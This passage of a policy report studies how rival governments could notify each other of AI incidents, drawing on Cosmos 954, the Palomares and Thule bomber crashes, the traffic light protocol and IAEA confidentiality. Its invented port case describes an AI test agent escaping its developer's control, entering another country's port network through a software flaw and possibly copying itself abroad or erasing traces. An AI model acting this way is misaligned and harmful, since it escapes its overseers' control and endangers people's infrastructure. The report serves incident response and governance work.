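American and Chinese nuclear laboratories cooperated on protecting and monitoring nuclear material from 1994 to 1999. They concentrated on procedures and general techniques, not specific designs. The two countries later opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

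The Soviet case is encouraging for AI incidents because the useful idea could be shared without the secret design. But Soviet engineers could take years to build a lock, while a port with an intruder in its network needs something it can use the same day. Technicians on both sides of an AI channel should therefore practise before an incident, perhaps by exchanging indicators from an old attack that is already public.

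### Would a rival install its adversary's code?

B's officials would be right to refuse a program written by A's government. It could contain a hidden way into the port, and they might not find it even if they had the source code. An AI filter would be riskier, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden weakness. Similarly, Pakistani officers could have worried that an American lock offered to them might let the United States disable their weapons.

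This objection applies mainly to software. A list of addresses is plain text, and B's technicians can use their own tools to search their logs for those addresses. They can read a short detection rule line by line, test it on an isolated copy of the network, or write their own version. A safe setting is only advice. The patch can come from QuayDesk's vendor, whose software the port already runs, although B might still want to test it if the vendor were based in A.

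A plain-text list can also do harm if it is false, because B could block a legitimate supplier or waste a week searching for a nonexistent intruder. B should therefore search its own logs for the listed addresses first and block them only if the logs support the warning. A shouldn't require B to report what it finds, since B may suspect A of using the list to learn about B's network.

### Artifacts for the port case

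A could choose these artifacts for the invented port case:

| Artifact | What A does | What B could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe setting | Advises the operator on the first day to disconnect QuayDesk | Little beyond the fact that QuayDesk has a serious flaw |
| Indicators of compromise | Sends the agent's addresses and file fingerprints on the first day, with dates | Part of the agent's route, and how much the developer recorded |
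| Accounts to revoke | Names the port accounts the agent used, without their passwords | That the agent could take over accounts |
| Detection rule | Sends a general rule for unusual activity by QuayDesk, and keeps back any rule that matches the exact attack | Some of what A considers suspicious |
| Input filter | Gives it only to the vendor, because it would show which request triggers the flaw | Nothing, unless the vendor passes it on |
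| Patch | Leaves the vendor to release it to all customers at once | The flaw itself, perhaps within hours |

B's technicians could find most of the indicators in their own logs eventually, so A gives away little by sending them early. A should also ask the operator to halt log deletion immediately, because the earliest records, from when the agent entered on 3 March, will be deleted first.

The vendor should tell customers the patch's release date in advance so they can schedule staff to install it, and should not publish the changed code before then. The port should keep QuayDesk disconnected until its technicians have installed the patch, since attackers may be using the flaw by the end of release day.

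## Telling a country about hazardous hardware on its soil

In the invented port case, A must warn B about something dangerous that A built and lost control of inside B's territory. Governments have faced the same problem when their satellites and bombers crashed in other countries. The machines were secret, but people on the ground needed to know what had landed near them. The case with the fullest public record is Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978.

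### What Moscow said about Cosmos 954

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 tracked American warships by radar and was powered by a reactor holding about 45 kilograms of enriched uranium. The reactor was supposed to move to a higher orbit at the end of the mission but did not. American trackers noticed on 7 November 1977 that the satellite was slowly falling (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018, *Operation Morning Light*). Soviet controllers lost control of it on 6 January 1978, and American analysts then expected it to come down on 23 or 24 January.

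The United States asked the Soviet Union about the satellite on 12 January. The Soviet reply, two days later, described the reactor as "explosive-proof" and said that it should burn up in the atmosphere. Some parts might still reach the ground and cause "insignificant local contamination", which would require "limited usual measures of cleaning up". One American official wondered what the usual measures were for a reactor falling from space. *Cosmos 954*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme from that month, reported that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, pressed for firmer assurances on 17 January, above all that the reactor could not explode like a bomb when it came down. The Soviet Union answered that the reactor would not go critical, meaning it would not start a chain reaction.

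Power and Keeling (2018) write in *Cleaning up Cosmos* that the Soviet Union notified the United States in December. But the American chronology that Dean and Lackenbauer reprint shows the United States making the first approach in January. The chronology is probably more reliable, because an official who worked on the case compiled it the same year.

Canada heard nothing from the Soviet Union before the crash. It learned of the danger from the United States on about 19 January, more than ten weeks after American trackers had noticed the problem. American officials had kept quiet because they could not yet say where the satellite would fall and thought there was nothing the public could do to prepare. They also worried that telling more governments would make a leak more likely. Because of the delay, many of the Canadian agencies involved had less than a day to get ready, while American search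 teams had seven weeks.

A few hours after the crash, a Canadian official gave the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa a list of questions and asked for urgent, precise answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the ambassador replied that any surviving parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that there should be no sizeable hazard. He also offered to send specialists to help with the clean-up and take away the remains. Canada turned down the offer, having already accepted American help, and repeated that it needed answers.

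Canadian officials asked again on 27 January, 8 February, 28 February and 13 April. Papers Past's *‘Contact’ may be satellite debris*, a newspaper report from the first week, mentions that they wanted to know the precise nature of the uranium fuel. On 21 March, eight weeks after the crash, the Soviet embassy sent some information, including that the reactor had a beryllium reflector. It sent more on 31 May. Canada said the May note in particular helped it decide what to do, but the winter search had ended almost six weeks earlier. The Soviet Union never said how many rods the satellite had contained.

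### Searching without the answers

The searchers could not learn what they needed by asking, so they had to take measurements. Canadian Hercules aircraft with American and Canadian radiation detectors flew a grid over a strip 600 kilometres long and 50 wide. Each hour of flying required about four hours of computer analysis. When a detector registered something, one helicopter dropped a coloured streamer on the spot and another brought a three-person team to look for the source.

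Luck also played a part. On 28 January, two members of an expedition wintering in the area found twisted metal in the ice of the Thelon River and examined it, not yet knowing that a satellite had crashed. Doctors later found that they had absorbed about as much radiation as one or two X-rays give. On 4 February, a team found far more dangerous debris, beryllium rods and cylinders giving off more than 100 roentgens an hour. A health physicist on the team said that someone who held an object twice as radioactive for two hours would probably die.

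The Soviet assurances were partly right. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* notes that the core broke up high in the atmosphere, more or less as the Soviet Union had said, but that searchers found potentially lethal fragments on the ice of Great Slave Lake. The Soviet statement about the core was broadly accurate but too general to help anyone decide what to do about a metal rod lying in the snow.

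Better answers would not have solved every problem with the search. Power and Keeling describe batteries that died in the cold, helicopters that would not restart and maps that did not cover the whole area. On 30 January, a team with insensitive Canadian detectors declared the Dene community of Lutselk'e free of radiation, but later teams removed about 100 radioactive particles from it. Canada also explained the search badly. People in Lutselk'e saw soldiers in protective suits before they heard why the soldiers had come. At one public meeting, a resident asked, "If the risks are so small, why are you continuing the search?"

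An answer about the number of rods would have let the searchers tell whether they had found them all. Dan Billing, the emergency measures officer for the Northwest Territories at the time, feared that a trapper who had never heard of Cosmos 954 might pocket an attractive piece of metal. The searchers recovered only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's radioactive material. Officials considered the rest low-risk because it was widely scattered and becoming less radioactive.

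### What the silence protected

The Soviet Union had a real secret to protect. In *COSMOS 954* (1978), a summary written that March, the CIA expected it to keep using satellites of this kind to watch American and allied naval exercises. But the debris revealed part of what the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret.

The day after the crash, the CIA's *RORSAT ENTERS IN CANADA* (1978) assumed that the reactor's fuel was in graphite discs, which would be lethal within ten feet if they landed whole. By the end of the year, Landingham and Casey's *Morning light cleanup and recovery operation* (1978) had identified the fuel as an alloy of uranium with about 10 percent molybdenum, using debris from Canada and simulations at an American weapons laboratory. Canadian scientists also estimated the reactor's power. By staying silent, the Soviet Union kept the fuel's composition secret for a few months at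 most, but the searchers needed the information during those months.

Silence also allowed speculation about an attack. The CIA's *COSMOS 954, CRASH OF A RORSAT* (1978) collected foreign reports suggesting that an American weapon had brought the satellite down. A Soviet scientist said on 4 February that the satellite might have hit an object "of natural or artificial origin". The CIA thought this was probably a way to save face, since a collision would not have been Moscow's fault. The suggestion was risky between rivals because Soviet military officers might have believed it.

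### Who paid

The search cost Canada about C$14 million. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove negligence. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as wages that it would have paid anyway.

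Canada also argued that the Soviet Union had made matters worse by giving no warning and answering late. In April 1981, the two governments settled for C$3 million. The agreement does not mention liability or the missing warning, so we can't tell whether any of the money was for failing to warn Canada or answering late. There was no specific rule on warnings to break, as Sweden's foreign minister complained after the crash. A government that can expect to pay about a fifth of the cost three years later has little financial reason to answer sooner.

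### The American bombers at Palomares and Thule

The United States had twice been in the Soviet position. On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft above the Spanish coast, killing seven airmen. Three bombs landed around the village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the surrounding land, but there was no nuclear explosion. The fourth fell into the sea.

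American officials soon told the Spanish government that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, and Spanish scientists joined the clean-up. The US Air Force took three days to admit publicly that there had been nuclear weapons on board, and it insisted that nobody's health was at risk. The United States did not admit that a bomb was missing until 2 March, although a fleet of ships had been searching the sea for weeks. On 8 March, the American ambassador swam off a nearby beach to show that the water was safe.

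The navy recovered the bomb in April and let reporters photograph it. If showing the outside of the weapon was harmless, admitting that one was missing could hardly have revealed its design. A local fisherman who had seen it come down by parachute helped the navy decide where to look, which is a good practical reason to tell people what they might have seen. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to South Carolina but left some plutonium behind. In 2015, the two countries were still discussing how to remove more.

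In the second accident, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The bombs' conventional explosives again went off and spread plutonium. The United States acknowledged the weapons almost at once, and Danish scientists took part in the response.

The political secret lasted longer. Denmark publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory, but in 1957 its prime minister, H. C. Hansen, privately let the Americans know he would not object to them in Greenland. The Danish public found out only in 1995. That year the government also paid compensation to about 1,700 people who had worked at the base, after a long campaign over their health.

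American officials were less open about a search of the seabed in the summer of 1968. Under instructions from that July, staff were to describe it to the Danes as a survey, without saying that they were also looking for a missing weapon part. The instructions later became public and encouraged claims that the United States had abandoned a whole bomb under the ice. A Danish inquiry concluded in 2009 that all four bombs had broken up in the crash, so the officials had concealed something less alarming than what people came to suspect.

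Spain and Denmark both hosted American bases, so these accidents are a weaker guide to how rivals behave than Cosmos 954 is. But they suggest that a host government can receive the most important facts within days without learning how a bomb works. They also show that telling the government is not the same as telling the people who live beside the wreckage, and secrecy towards those people caused much of the lasting distrust.

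### How notification became a rule

The Cosmos 954 crash led the United Nations to take up the use of nuclear power in space. Notification was one of the easier subjects. Sholtis and Rashkow, two American officials, reported that the legal negotiators had approved two principles on notification of a re-entry while they still disagreed about the full set. The negotiations took about a decade, according to a later United Nations paper.

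The result was the UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992), a resolution that is not binding in the way a treaty is. Under these principles, a launching state must inform the countries concerned as soon as it knows that a satellite is malfunctioning and may bring radioactive material down to Earth. This would have applied during the weeks in which Canada heard nothing. The state must also give the information needed to predict the satellite's path and area of impact, and send updates more often as re-entry approaches.

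The launching state must also say whether the power source is a reactor or a radioisotope generator, which makes electricity from the heat of decaying material. It must describe the "probable physical form, amount and general radiological characteristics" of the fuel and of any radioactive parts likely to reach the ground. But it only has to give the "general function" of the spacecraft. The principles do not require it to disclose the reactor's blueprints, the performance of its radar or the cause of the malfunction.

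Any other state that can track the satellite should also tell the countries at risk and the UN Secretary-General what it knows. The United States could not easily justify its ten weeks of silence under that rule today. After the crash, the launching state must offer help and provide it promptly if the affected country asks. It should also answer further questions promptly, but only "as far as reasonably practicable", which gives a reluctant government some room to delay.

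The table compares the 1992 list with the questions that someone on the ground would ask.

| Responder's question | What the 1992 principles require | What Canada lacked in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | The type of power source and the general function of the spacecraft | A Soviet description of the reactor until March |
| Where is it? | Data for predicting the path and impact area, with updates | Any Soviet warning before the crash |
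| How dangerous is it? | The form, amount and general radioactivity of what may reach the ground | Timely details of the fuel |
| How many pieces should I look for? | No explicit count, only the amount of material | The number of rods |
| What must I not touch? | No handling instructions | Specific advice on dangerous parts |
| Whom can I ask? | A contact address and prompt replies where practicable | Timely answers to its questions |

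Under the principles, responders have to work out from the physics how to handle the hardware, which a national nuclear agency can do but a trapper or a village police officer can't.

### Facts about effects and facts about design

The 1992 list works because it mostly covers effects (what the object can do to people and how they can protect themselves) rather than design (how it was built and why it performs well). A responder needs to know that a rod is highly radioactive. The calculations that determined its place in the reactor would help only someone trying to understand or copy the machine.

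Some facts belong to both groups. The physical form of the fuel is part of a reactor's design, but it also affects whether the fuel burns up or lands in dangerous lumps. An engineer might learn something about the reactor from the number of rods, but a search team can also use that number to know when it can stop. If a fact would change what the responder does, the sender should look for a way to state the practical consequence without the engineering behind it.

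An invented Soviet notice about Cosmos 954 could have read:

> A satellite with a nuclear reactor is likely to fall on 24 January along the attached path. Most of the fuel should burn up, but we are not certain. Up to 40 metal rods, each about as long as a hand, may reach the ground. They are dangerous even to stand near. Keep people away, do not pick anything up, and report anything you find. We will update the path every six hours. Call this number with questions.

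The notice contains only the minimum facts: what the object is, where and when it may land, what harm it can do, how many dangerous pieces there may be and what they look like, how to handle them, what the sender does not know, and whom to call. It leaves out the radar, the reactor's power and the reason for the failure. The United States already knew roughly what the satellite was for, so the notice would have done the Soviet Union little harm beyond embarrassing it and revealing whatever an analyst could learn from the rods.

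### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Radioactive debris mostly stays where it falls, although wind carried some of the smallest particles from Cosmos 954 south towards Alberta and Saskatchewan. An AI agent, unlike debris, may be able to copy itself to a computer in a third country while officials are still drafting the warning. The sender therefore has to say whether the agent could spread and which connections it had, and the list of countries to warn may grow by the hour.

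The recipient can also measure debris. Canada did not have to believe the Soviet ambassador's statement that there was no sizeable hazard, because it could send an aircraft with a detector. B's technicians have no equivalent instrument for checking whether an agent is still in their network. If they search and find nothing, the agent may have gone, it may have erased its traces, or they may have looked in the wrong place. They depend much more on the sender's records, so a Soviet-style refusal to answer would harm them more than it harmed Canada.

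Radioactive debris also becomes less dangerous with time. By September 1978, radiation from the small particles had fallen to about a fifth of its January level. But a hidden account or stolen password keeps working until someone finds and cancels it, so a vague assurance that the danger will fade is of little use.

The distinction between effects and design is also less clear for AI. The radioactivity of a rod reveals almost nothing about how well a satellite can find warships, but even a careful account of an AI intrusion reveals some of what the agent can do, as the tearline for the port case showed. The sender will therefore have to sort even the facts about effects by who needs them and how soon.

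## Sorting the information into tiers

A can divide the notification into tiers, which are levels of detail that each have their own recipients and conditions of release. In the invented case, the port manager needs only one instruction from A, to disconnect QuayDesk, and needs it within the hour. The technicians who clean the network need far more detail but can wait until the evening. QuayDesk's vendor needs the method itself. A single message for all of them would either arrive late or give the method to people who have no use for it.

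### Four designs to borrow from

Security teams already attach sharing limits to what they send one another. *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) points out that organisations classify information in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes it hard to share anything sensitive quickly. The traffic light protocol addresses this with four labels that limit how far recipients may pass something on. The National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Center created it in 1999, and FIRST, the international body of incident response teams, took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* contains the current rules.

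The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, sorts messages by purpose. Its May 2026 issue brief separates information sharing (an ongoing exchange of findings), incident reporting (a formal notice to an authority) and incident response (containing the damage and recovering from it).

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by the harm a leak could do. It advises the British and American AI safety institutes on what to tell their counterparts in an international network.

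Of the four designs, only the one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is meant for rivals. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* previewed it in 2026, before the two governments had agreed to set up a channel.

| Design | Levels | Recipients | Trigger | Assumption about trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light protocol | Red, amber, green and clear, with a stricter form of amber | Red: named individuals. Amber: the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know. Green: the wider security community. Clear: anyone | The sender's judgement of the risk from wider sharing | Recipients will respect the label |
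| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing, reporting, response | Sharing: companies, researchers and governments. Reporting: an authority. Response: internal teams and affected parties | Sharing is continuous, reporting follows an event that meets set criteria, and response starts once someone identifies an incident | Sharing depends heavily on trust, while reporting usually rests on a legal duty |
| Thurnherr | Share by default, decide case by case, withhold by default | The network of institutes, or perhaps a few close allies for withheld material | The likely harm from a leak | Members are partners, but each additional one makes a leak more likely |
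| Elmgren and Koh | Three tiers that draw on the Forum's distinctions | Foreign ministries and technical agencies in both countries | An urgent, large-scale danger to life or property, plus routine exchanges | Both governments see a benefit in the channel |

The traffic light labels would cause problems if governments used them in the port case. If A marked its warning red, the duty officer at B's emergency team could not tell anyone else, including the port. The stricter form of amber would let the officer tell colleagues, but not the port operator, which is a separate organisation. Ordinary amber would let the team tell its clients, but FIRST counts all of a national team's constituents as clients, and these could include much of B's government. A would therefore have to write its own limit next to the label, which the protocol allows.

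The protocol also has a narrower purpose than secrecy law. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes it as a way to exchange sensitive but unclassified information. The protocol contains no encryption rules and is not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. It also wouldn't release a company from a reporting law like China's two-day rule.

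The Forum's scheme also lets members use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving their defences against a known attack. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The members have signed an agreement with one another, whereas A would have no practical way to enforce such a promise against B.

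Thurnherr asks two main questions about the information: does it include anything sensitive or proprietary, and could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? If the answer to both is no, as with definitions of an AI incident, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is a clear yes, they should keep it out of the network. They should decide unclear cases individually.

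Thurnherr puts detailed reports of hacking incidents at leading AI companies in the withheld group, although less detailed versions might be suitable to share. If A applied this test to its whole incident report, it would send B nothing, so it should apply the test to each fact separately. The test also needs an extra question for emergencies, because Thurnherr weighs benefits such as trust and shared research but not the safety of someone in immediate danger.

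Elmgren and Koh's three tiers set out when the two countries would use the channel and how it would work in each case. The tiers draw on the Forum's distinctions, so they probably separate kinds of communication more than degrees of secrecy. The channel would be voluntary and would carry technical facts, not accusations. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run it because military lines are more vulnerable to political disputes. One existing line, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Regular exchanges between emergencies would keep the new channel working.

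Later work from the institute fills in some of the procedure. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren add a joint review after each incident. A memo that IAPS published after the two countries had agreed on a channel recommends a standard text template. A template would make tiers much easier to use, because the two sides could decide before an incident which fields belong in each tier.

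In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed an American coordinator for reports on dangerous AI capabilities, partly in response to weaknesses in a reporting system under an executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the proposal is now mainly of historical interest. Responsibility is still divided, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of model evaluation or risk-reduction diplomacy with China. In both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, so anyone setting up a channel would need to name in advance who can release each tier.

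### What should decide the tier

Tiers can follow the severity of the incident, the sensitivity of the information or the identity of the recipient. Severity is a good guide to how quickly A should write, but not to how much it should say. After a catastrophic failure, a recipient may need only a one-line instruction to disconnect a machine, while cleaning up a minor intrusion may require pages of detail. A should give each recipient what they need to act, and use the sensitivity of the information to decide whether to attach conditions.

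Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. A first alert could mostly fit that description, although the fact that an incident occurred may itself be sensitive.

### Whether the first alert should be automatic

An automatic first alert would stop officials from delaying an embarrassing message. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes immediate international escalation for three events, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The World Health Organization similarly requires notification of even a single case of smallpox.

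The argument for not waiting until harm is confirmed is that the company that notices the problem often can't see the damage. Gomez and Machado give the example of stolen weights in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. The developer may know the weights are gone but not what the thieves do with them. By the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

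Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five incidents warranted escalation, two warranted a lesser alert, and three warranted no international response. One of the lesser alerts concerned an autonomous agent in the loss-of-control category, so governments would need a more precise definition of loss of control before making it an automatic trigger.

Between rivals, the trigger should also require danger to the other country. If A's agent had escaped its test but never left A's own network, a warning would have given B information about the agent without protecting anyone. The automatic rule could therefore apply when, as in the port case, a developer has lost control of a system that has reached, or could plausibly reach, computers in B.

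Near misses fit better in a voluntary exchange. The Forum warns that a broad reporting duty can make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that people share less if an informal exchange can trigger formal obligations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and considers roles for both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

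Urgent alerts work poorly for slow harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from chatbots, which is continuous and occurs in many countries. A rule that required an alert whenever such harm crossed a border would apply permanently, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of the harm instead. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow-onset problems from their channel, which seems right for alerts that go to a duty officer.

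A deadline for the first alert also needs a defined starting point. GCSP notes that China requires rapid reporting of serious AI incidents, but under New York's RAISE Act a developer has about 72 hours. A government with a rule like New York's could be three days late even if it sent its warning within four hours of hearing from the developer. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue against waiting for it to improve before building the channel.

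### Releasing more, and correcting mistakes

Once A has sent the alert, it needs rules for releasing more. Three developments should lead A to reconsider what it is holding back:

- B's technicians can't make the port safe with what they have.
- The danger spreads, for instance because the agent's files turn up on a 41st machine.
- A fix becomes available, so that the withheld method is less useful to an attacker.

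A friendlier diplomatic mood should not be on this list, because it would turn safety information into a reward.

In return, B should confirm receipt, name a technical contact, use the material only for protection and ask before sharing it more widely. A shouldn't make sharing urgent facts conditional on any of this, because the port is still in danger even if nobody in B replies.

Early messages will contain mistakes. The Forum cautions that deadlines can produce unreliable reports if the people setting them assume that investigators have already found the cause. In its first alert, A should therefore separate what it has confirmed from what it doesn't know, and promise an update at a fixed time.

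Each message also needs a number so that a correction can identify the message it replaces. The correction should state which fact has changed and what the recipient should now do differently. A should send it to everyone who received the original, and B should forward it to anyone it told. Corrections can be embarrassing. If A raises the number of affected machines from 40 to 46, B learns that A's records were incomplete, but leaving six machines infected would be worse.

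### The port-case notification

A's emergency team could send this first alert, which is invented, to B's emergency team and the port operator:

> Alert 1, 12 March, 18:00 UTC. An AI agent from a test in Country A entered the port operator's network on 3 March through QuayDesk, a cargo-booking program. The developer has stopped the agent. Disconnect QuayDesk now. Check the cranes before anyone works beneath them. Stop deleting logs. We have confirmed that the agent reached 40 machines, including the crane-scheduling server. Any crane fault since 3 March may be related. We don't know whether the agent left anything behind that still works. No fix for QuayDesk exists yet. You may share this with anyone who needs it to make the port safe. Please confirm receipt and name a technical contact. We will write again by 06:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed.

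A would put the rest in a technical annex or hold it in reserve, to be released only if certain conditions are met. The table shows a hypothetical plan.

| Information | Tier | Recipient and time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected software, date of entry, current danger and safety advice | First alert | B's emergency team and the port operator, within four hours of A's government learning of the intrusion | The port can act on it without specialist help, and lawyers can clear these fields in advance |
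| Accounts the agent used, without passwords | Technical annex | Named technicians in B, as soon as B provides a contact | Someone could use the accounts again until the operator closes them |
| List of the 40 machines | Technical annex | The same technicians, later that day | It tells them where to start, but it is also a partial map of the port's network |
| The agent's addresses and file fingerprints, with dates | Technical annex | The same technicians, later that day | B could find most of these traces itself, but more slowly |
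| General rule for detecting unusual activity by QuayDesk | Technical annex | The same technicians, later that day | It helps them search without explaining the flaw |
| How the agent used the flaw, and any rule that matches the exact attack | Reserved | The vendor at once, and B's emergency team only on conditions | Anyone who has it can attack other customers until they install a fix |
| The agent's weights, instructions and full record, and details of the developer's monitoring | Outside the notification | Nobody in B | B can make the port safe without them |

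If B hasn't named a contact by evening, A should send the annex to an address the two emergency teams agreed on before the incident. A should encrypt the annex, because its list of machines and accounts would help anyone trying to attack the port.

A could release the method to B's emergency team once the vendor has published a fix, since a skilled reader could then work out the flaw from the patch anyway. A could also release it earlier if B's technicians have searched with the annex, still can't tell whether the port is safe, and explain why the method would help. An early release would need the developer's consent and a senior official's approval, and A should first warn QuayDesk's other customers to restrict the program.

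### What B can do, and what it learns about A

The port operator needs only the first alert to disconnect QuayDesk, keep people away from the cranes and save its oldest logs. B's government also learns from it about A's agent and the nine-day delay, and B's hackers learn that QuayDesk has a serious flaw, though not where the flaw is. A can't remove any of these facts without making the alert much less useful.

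The annex lets technicians close the accounts, check the 40 machines and look for files the agent left behind. An analyst in B could also use it to trace the agent's route and estimate how fast it moved. If A blurred the times to hide the agent's speed, the search would slow down, and the port's own logs probably contain many of the exact times anyway. The annex also reveals how much the developer records about its agents, which is a more lasting disclosure.

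The reserved method would let B's emergency team write an exact detection rule and look for other intruders who had used the same flaw. It would also give B's government a working attack on every customer that had not yet protected itself, and much better evidence of the agent's skill. Once QuayDesk was offline, the method would add little protection for most ports, so A sends it last.

### How tiers fail

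Officials may put almost everything in the most restricted tier, because they can lose their jobs for releasing a damaging fact but will rarely be criticized for withholding a useful one. A can counter this by giving each type of information a default tier in the template and requiring a written reason for any stricter treatment. Restrictions should also expire unless someone renews them. For example, if nobody renews the hold on the QuayDesk method after the vendor releases a fix, B's emergency team should automatically receive the method.

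The existence of a restricted tier can also give something away. If A's alerts said "further details are available to cleared recipients" only when A had found a new kind of attack, B would learn to treat that sentence as a warning about A's capabilities. A should print the sentence on every alert, whether or not it has more details. American intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny that they have records for a similar reason. This method works less well for the annex, because B can see its length and how quickly it arrives.

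Recipients may also ignore the limits. FIRST makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand and can follow the labels, but its protocol sets no penalty for breaking them. The labels still prevent honest mistakes by technicians who would otherwise not know whom they could tell. They won't stop an intelligence service, so if A couldn't accept a fact leaking, it should move that fact from the annex to the reserved material.

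If B misuses an annex, A could reasonably send less technical detail next time. But A should keep sending first alerts, because the people working under the cranes would still need them.

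## Passing information through a neutral body

In the invented port case, A plans to give B's emergency team the QuayDesk method once the vendor has released a fix, but B has to trust A to do this. A custodian is a third party that both sides trust to hold or check information that neither will give the other directly. It could keep the method and give it to B's team when the fix is released. B would no longer depend on A's goodwill, and A would know that B could not get the method early by pressuring a nervous official.

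A custodian could also check a claim and report only the result. B wants to know whether the developer has stopped the agent, but A won't let B read the developer's logs. The custodian's engineers could read them and tell B yes or no.

Between emergencies, a custodian could collect reports of near misses from companies in both countries and remove the companies' names. It might then notice that an American laboratory and a Chinese one had each lost control of an agent because of the same fault in their testing software. Neither laboratory could see that pattern alone, and neither would be likely to report its incident to the other's government.

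A custodian needs legal immunity, so that no court or police force can seize its files or make its staff testify. It needs engineers who understand AI agents, because otherwise it could only repeat what A told it. Its storage has to be secure against the intelligence services of both countries. Each government also needs a reason to trust the custodian, such as a say in choosing its staff or the custodian's long record of keeping secrets.

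### Why governments share secrets with international bodies

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call a problem like A's a disclosure dilemma. A government faces one when it would gain from revealing what it knows but would suffer if the information spread widely. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, which alerted Serbian leaders and let them remove the evidence. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publish them.

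Leaving out the sensitive details reduces the harm but gives other governments less reason to believe the claim. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can solve this with a "confidentiality system", meaning secure storage, rules on who may see each document and penalties for leaks. The organisation receives the details, checks them and announces only its conclusion.

A clear example is the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The United States supported the tribunal but at first withheld much of its intelligence. The tribunal then held more hearings in private and used intelligence as leads to other evidence. American officials began to share more, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

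*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines compiled data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It finds that governments shared more intelligence after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The trade chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance* reports a similar pattern at the World Trade Organization, where better protection for business secrets led to more disclosure and more trade cooperation in the affected industries.

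The evidence that confidentiality encourages sharing is fairly strong, because the pattern appears in very different fields. The effect on proliferation is harder to isolate, because the IAEA also changed how it looked for hidden facilities after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had concealed a large weapons programme. That change could have deterred some governments by itself.

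The theory also fits AI incidents imperfectly. Most of the governments in these cases wanted to expose someone else's violation, whereas A would be reporting its own failure. A would benefit mainly by convincing B that the intrusion was an accident. Carnegie and Carson count clearing one's name as a reason to share, but they warn that governments choose which secrets to hand over. A could give a custodian the logs that support its account and withhold the rest.

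### How the IAEA handles two kinds of secret

The IAEA receives confidential information from the countries it inspects and intelligence about them from other countries. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), an Iranian letter published by the IAEA, quotes at length from Iran's agreement with the agency. The agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any other state, but it may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. Employees must keep the information secret after they leave.

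Under one clause, Iran can ask inspectors to examine its most sensitive design information on Iranian premises, so that the agency never takes a copy. This would be especially useful for AI, because a custodian could read the developer's logs in A under the same rule and leave with only its answer. American law already allows similar visits. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, requires the companies it licenses to show authorised IAEA representatives classified information relevant to an inspection.

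Intelligence from member states is more troublesome. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that verification needs it because spies are better at finding the first hints of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and check. But Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, says governments protect their sources by degrading evidence such as photographs before handing it over, which makes it harder for the custodian to authenticate.

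The agency has sometimes rejected what powerful members told it. In 2003, its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. His successor, Yukiya Amano, judged intelligence about Iran to be authentic and published his findings. Hibbs thinks the agency's credibility in such cases ultimately depends on the director, which makes it vulnerable to a bad appointment. An AI custodian would need the same freedom to tell B that A's account was false.

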